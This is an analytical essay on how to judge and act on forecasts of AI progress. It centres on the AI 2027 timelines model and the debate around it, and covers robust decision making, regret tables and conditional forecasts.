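The hardest problem is that nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. If Anthropic's next model proves safe, the delay may have prevented an accident, or the model might have been safe without it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't even confirm how long the delay was, because they never saw the original schedule. The allocation score avoids this problem by assuming that supplies meet a need without changing it, so it can't be applied to vaccines. Most precautions against AI risk are more like vaccines, because they are meant to change the outcome.

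Even when the alternative is known, luck can hide a model's value. In the example of the 100 risks, Model B saves 25 on average, but the saving depends on how many of the 50 riskier cases would have gone wrong. By chance, Model B would do worse than Model A 11% of the time and the same another 11%. Companies face far fewer than 100 decisions about AI takeoff, so luck matters even more.

An experiment could provide better evidence. A government might randomly assign officials to two groups and give both the same decision. One group would see only a trend line, while the other would also see the model. The organizers would fix the payoffs beforehand and score each choice across many simulated futures. Gerding and colleagues recommend pilot studies and simulation exercises for epidemic forecasts. For AI, the simulated futures would have to come from several rival models, because officials who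 had seen the model being tested would have an unfair advantage if it generated all of them.

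## Deciding whether to act on a model that has not passed

Testing a model can take years, and people often have to decide sooner. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of its launch, and some changed careers, saved more or put off having children because they thought powerful AI might be close. In June 2025, titotal argued that nobody should base such decisions on the scenario's timelines model.

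### The three positions

Titotal, a physicist by training, wants a model to have strong conceptual support or to match existing data before people act on it, and thought the AI Futures Project's model did neither. Titotal doesn't mind rough models as intellectual exercises, but objected that the AI Futures Project presented this one as rigorous research, attached it to a short story and promoted both on podcasts. Titotal didn't offer a rival forecast, expecting it to be just as shaky and to make people overconfident. Instead, Titotal advised choosing plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

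Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that physics is the wrong standard, because the future of AI is much less well understood than anything physicists model. People who reject the model still have to decide, and most will fall back on intuition. Lifland gave the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone might enrol despite putting the chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work) arriving before graduation at 10%. Someone without a forecast still acts on an assumption about timing, for example by refusing to think about AGI, as if it were far away, or by avoiding all expensive commitments, as if it could be near.

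They also compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody can predict how such a war would go, but officers who have played it through are better prepared and less surprised.

A third writer, who works on AI governance, accepted titotal's technical criticisms but doubted that robust plans exist in that field. If AGI is a few years away, someone who wants to influence policy should perhaps join a state government or work with the current administration at once. If it is 30 years away, they would do better to spend a decade building expertise. A compromise might work badly in both cases. The writer added that people need good models to know whether they must hurry, but if they must, they have no time to build them.

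The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked titotal's demonstration that very different curves fit the same data. Both sides recommend plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, though Lifland and Kokotajlo add that the plans must also work if AGI comes soon. They disagree about whether a flawed model is better than intuition, whether its numbers mislead readers, and which mistake is worse.

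### Flawed models and intuition

Intuitive forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption. In an earlier survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Reframing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, and in an analysis of 95 older predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

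A model still relies on intuition, since its makers often have to guess the inputs. But writing the guesses down lets other people find mistakes, as titotal did. Finding them improves the next model but doesn't make the current one accurate. Anyone who relied on the AI 2027 timelines model before its makers corrected it was using a median date that was more than two years too early by the makers' later estimate. Lifland finds his explicit models far superior to his earlier estimates, but that is his own impression. Forecasters could test it with little effort by recording an intuitive probability before they build a model and later scoring both.

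The law school example also shows how little precision some decisions need. Suppose that the degree costs 200,000 dollars in fees and lost pay, that it adds 40,000 dollars a year to the student's income, and that the student expects to practise for 20 years unless AI takes over the work before graduation. Ignoring interest, the degree pays off if the probability $p$ of losing the whole career satisfies

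$$(1-p) \times 20 \times 40{,}000 > 200{,}000$$

which means any $p$ below 75%. A student who trusts a forecast of 10% and one who trusts a forecast of 50% should both enrol. Lifland is right that the choice assumes something about timelines, but here the assumption is so loose that a model would rarely change it.

Lifland also points out that "extreme uncertainty" is hard to act on without numbers. It could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance during three years of law school. Or it could mean giving some weight to the views of the heads of AI companies, many of whom expect AGI within a few years.

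### Whether the numbers mislead

Titotal worried that casual readers would see the charts and assume the forecast was a rigorous extrapolation. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that US Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China. According to the article's headline, Kokotajlo had changed his mind, because the new forecast put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. In late January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

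So readers tended to remember a single year and forget the probabilities around it. That supports titotal, though it doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

The comparison with war games supports using the *AI 2027* story for planning, but it doesn't support the odds that the timelines model gave. A war game can show a military that it would run out of missiles in the second week, but not how likely the war is. The story can help in the same way. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts like this, as defence planners do when they prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on the odds.

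Officers also replay a war game with different moves, whereas *AI 2027* follows one main path. CFG, a European think tank, started from 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and built a set of scenarios. The work took from August 2024 to April 2025, and CFG's staff had to keep revising the scenarios as AI changed.

### Which mistake costs more

The governance writer thinks most people react too little to the possibility of AGI, and that those who do react mostly choose sensible hedges. Someone who saves more or postpones a PhD can recover if AGI doesn't come, though this is less clear for someone who postpones having children. The writer concedes that in governance a false alarm might do more harm than a missed warning, since those who raise it lose credibility.

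Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early spending on technical staff and testing will still have been useful. But hasty regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and hold back open-source development, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They add that, in the extreme, people can use a possible catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

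I don't think the question has a general answer, because the costs belong to particular actions rather than to beliefs about timelines.

 The same forecast can justify hiring more safety testers and still fall well short of justifying a ban.

### What happened afterwards

In 2025 titotal thought it was too early to tell whether the recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Later measurements show that it persisted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate.

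The AI Futures Project's forecasts also swung widely. In January 2026, according to HotNews.ro, the project expected superintelligence around 2034, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo's view that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but swings of several years within ten months suggest that the project had been too confident. Titotal had said that even the wide ranges in *AI 2027* understated the uncertainty.

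The same events count against anyone who dismissed 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted readers to conclude that AGI might come soon, and that conclusion has held up better than their dates. How much better depends largely on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because of the redactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Naam rejects the aggressive forecasts but says the forecasters have been strikingly accurate in many cases.

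Nobody can score titotal's side in the same way, because titotal gave no dates or probabilities. Titotal did express confidence that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without more hardware, would not work, but that claim is still unresolved.

### Choosing a plan without a trusted probability

In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes distinguished two ways of using a model. If modellers know a system well, they can combine what they know into one model and use it in place of the system. If they don't, they can treat each model as a computer experiment that shows what would follow if a particular set of guesses were right. Thousands of these runs can show which guesses matter to a decision, even though no single run is a prediction.

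Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a method, robust decision making, which they set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst would apply it to AI roughly as follows:

1. List the plans that the decision maker could really adopt.
2. Build many plausible futures, varying the equations as well as the numbers.
3. Work out how each plan does in each future.
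4. Find what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
5. Change the plan to remove the failure, or choose the plan whose failures are easiest to bear.

Lempert and David Groves used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's existing plan tended to fail when rainfall declined, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less water seeped into the ground. The agency could start watching for that combination without agreeing on a climate forecast.

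#### Three plans and three timelines

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for the arrival of a superhuman coder. A crash programme spends heavily on emergency safeguards now. A slow build trains staff and develops standards over ten years. A staged plan sets up testing and emergency powers now, and expands them if AI passes agreed thresholds. The table gives an invented loss for each plan, including the plan's cost. A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans on the same timeline.

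| Plan | Arrives by the end of 2027 | Arrives around 2032 | Arrives after 2040 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 40 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Slow build | 100 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Staged plan | 55 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The staged plan is not the best choice on any single timeline, but it is never far behind. It is best on only one measure, keeping the government's largest regret small. A government that wanted to keep its largest loss small would choose the crash programme, which never loses more than 50.

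#### Where probabilities come back

Whoever draws up the table has to decide which futures to include. Without the 2027 column, the slow build is best on every remaining timeline. Leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so using the method still requires judging whether 2027 is plausible.

Probabilities also help to choose between plans that fail in different futures, but they don't need to be precise. If the two later timelines are equally likely, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss when the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 is between 14% and 57%. The slow build is better below that range, and the crash programme is better above it. Correcting the AI 2027 timelines model cut its probability for this outcome from about 55% to about 30%. Both figures are inside the range, so a government that had trusted the uncorrected model would still have chosen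 the staged plan.

The governance writer's objection is, in effect, that the staged plan may be worse than it looks. Suppose its losses are really 75, 30 and 25. It still has the smallest maximum regret, 35, but if the later timelines are equally likely, one of the other plans always has a lower expected loss. The choice is then between the crash programme and the slow build, and it changes at a probability of about 31%, so the correction from 55% to 30% would reverse it. A flawed model is therefore most dangerous when there is no good compromise, which is also when people most want a model to guide their decision.

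Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Staged plans may disappoint for the same reason, since a staged plan becomes a slow build if officials ignore the threshold when AI reaches it. Sarma and colleagues would use such indicators to structure regular reviews, without committing governments to a response in advance.

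They also sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it comes soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs mainly if it comes late. But they admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. Thezvi would reject both a plan that would take too long if the crucial events came in 2027 and a plan with no fallback if they came later.

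### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of AI progress can affect the progress it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The chip industry built its plans around the trend, and Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. An AI company's target can work the same way. HotNews.ro reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, while admitting that the company might completely fail to reach it.

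A warning can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and in November the project's forecasters called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with proposals for legislation. If companies slow down and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the earlier pace and useful in prompting the slowdown.

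Forecasters can keep the two apart by splitting the forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 40%, and the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

If companies slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36 for the slowdown forecast and 0.01 for the 10% forecast. The 60% forecast gets no score, because its condition was not met.

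This works only if the forecaster defines a slowdown in advance and names someone to judge it. Anthropic's decision to move the start of a training run from November to January is a borderline case. If forecasters wait until the end of 2027 to decide whether such delays count, those who were wrong can use the delays to excuse their errors.

Even a well-defined condition can distort the score, because companies are more likely to slow down when they see danger coming. Imagine 100 possible versions of 2027. In 50 of them, the milestone would arrive if nobody intervened, but companies notice and slow down in 30 of those 50 and in none of the others. The milestone then arrives in only 20 of the 70 versions without a slowdown, or 29%. A forecaster who correctly said "50% if nobody intervenes" would look overconfident if scored on those 70. The forecaster should therefore specify whether the number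 is the chance that the milestone arrives if nobody intervenes, or the share of cases without a slowdown in which it arrives. Evaluators can also score the model on measurements made before any slowdown began, and rerun it with the amount of compute that companies actually used.

Conditional forecasts are more useful to governments than unconditional ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are told an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change it. They suggest asking how timelines would differ under particular investment or diplomatic choices. Few models of AI progress can answer that well, because they would need to have the causes right.

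### What to publish with a model

A modeller can't stop people from acting on an untested model, but can make it easier for them to see what they are relying on. The AI 2027 timelines model could now carry a summary like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To explain why its makers thought 2027 was a plausible date for a superhuman coder |
| Tests passed | The faster-than-exponential version roughly reproduces past time horizons, after a bug fix |
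| Tests failed | The published code implied that AI tools slowed research down in 2022; one forecaster's median inputs gave far too long a time horizon for mid-2026 |
| Guessed parameters | The time horizon a superhuman coder needs (1.5 months or 10 years); how much faster each doubling is than the last (10%); how much a superhuman coder speeds up research (8.5 times) |
| Unsupported uses | Setting a deadline; estimating what a cap on training runs would do |

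The entry for guessed parameters should also give the forecast date at the low and high end of each guess, so readers can see which guesses matter. Sarma and colleagues want someone to compile the assumptions of all the leading models. This would show how much of the difference between forecasts comes from the inputs and how much from the equations. They also want modellers to disclose their funding and institutional ties.

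The modeller should date each version of the model, keep old versions online, and give the median forecast for the same milestone in each. With such a record, a journalist could have quickly seen how far Kokotajlo's forecast had actually moved by January 2026.

Modellers are most likely to leave out the entry on uses that the model doesn't support, and a general disclaimer like GATE's doesn't replace it. This entry belongs next to the headline chart, because people who share the chart will rarely share the appendix. It would have helped if *AI 2027* had said under its chart that 2027 was the most likely single year, but that the forecasters thought a later date was more likely than not.
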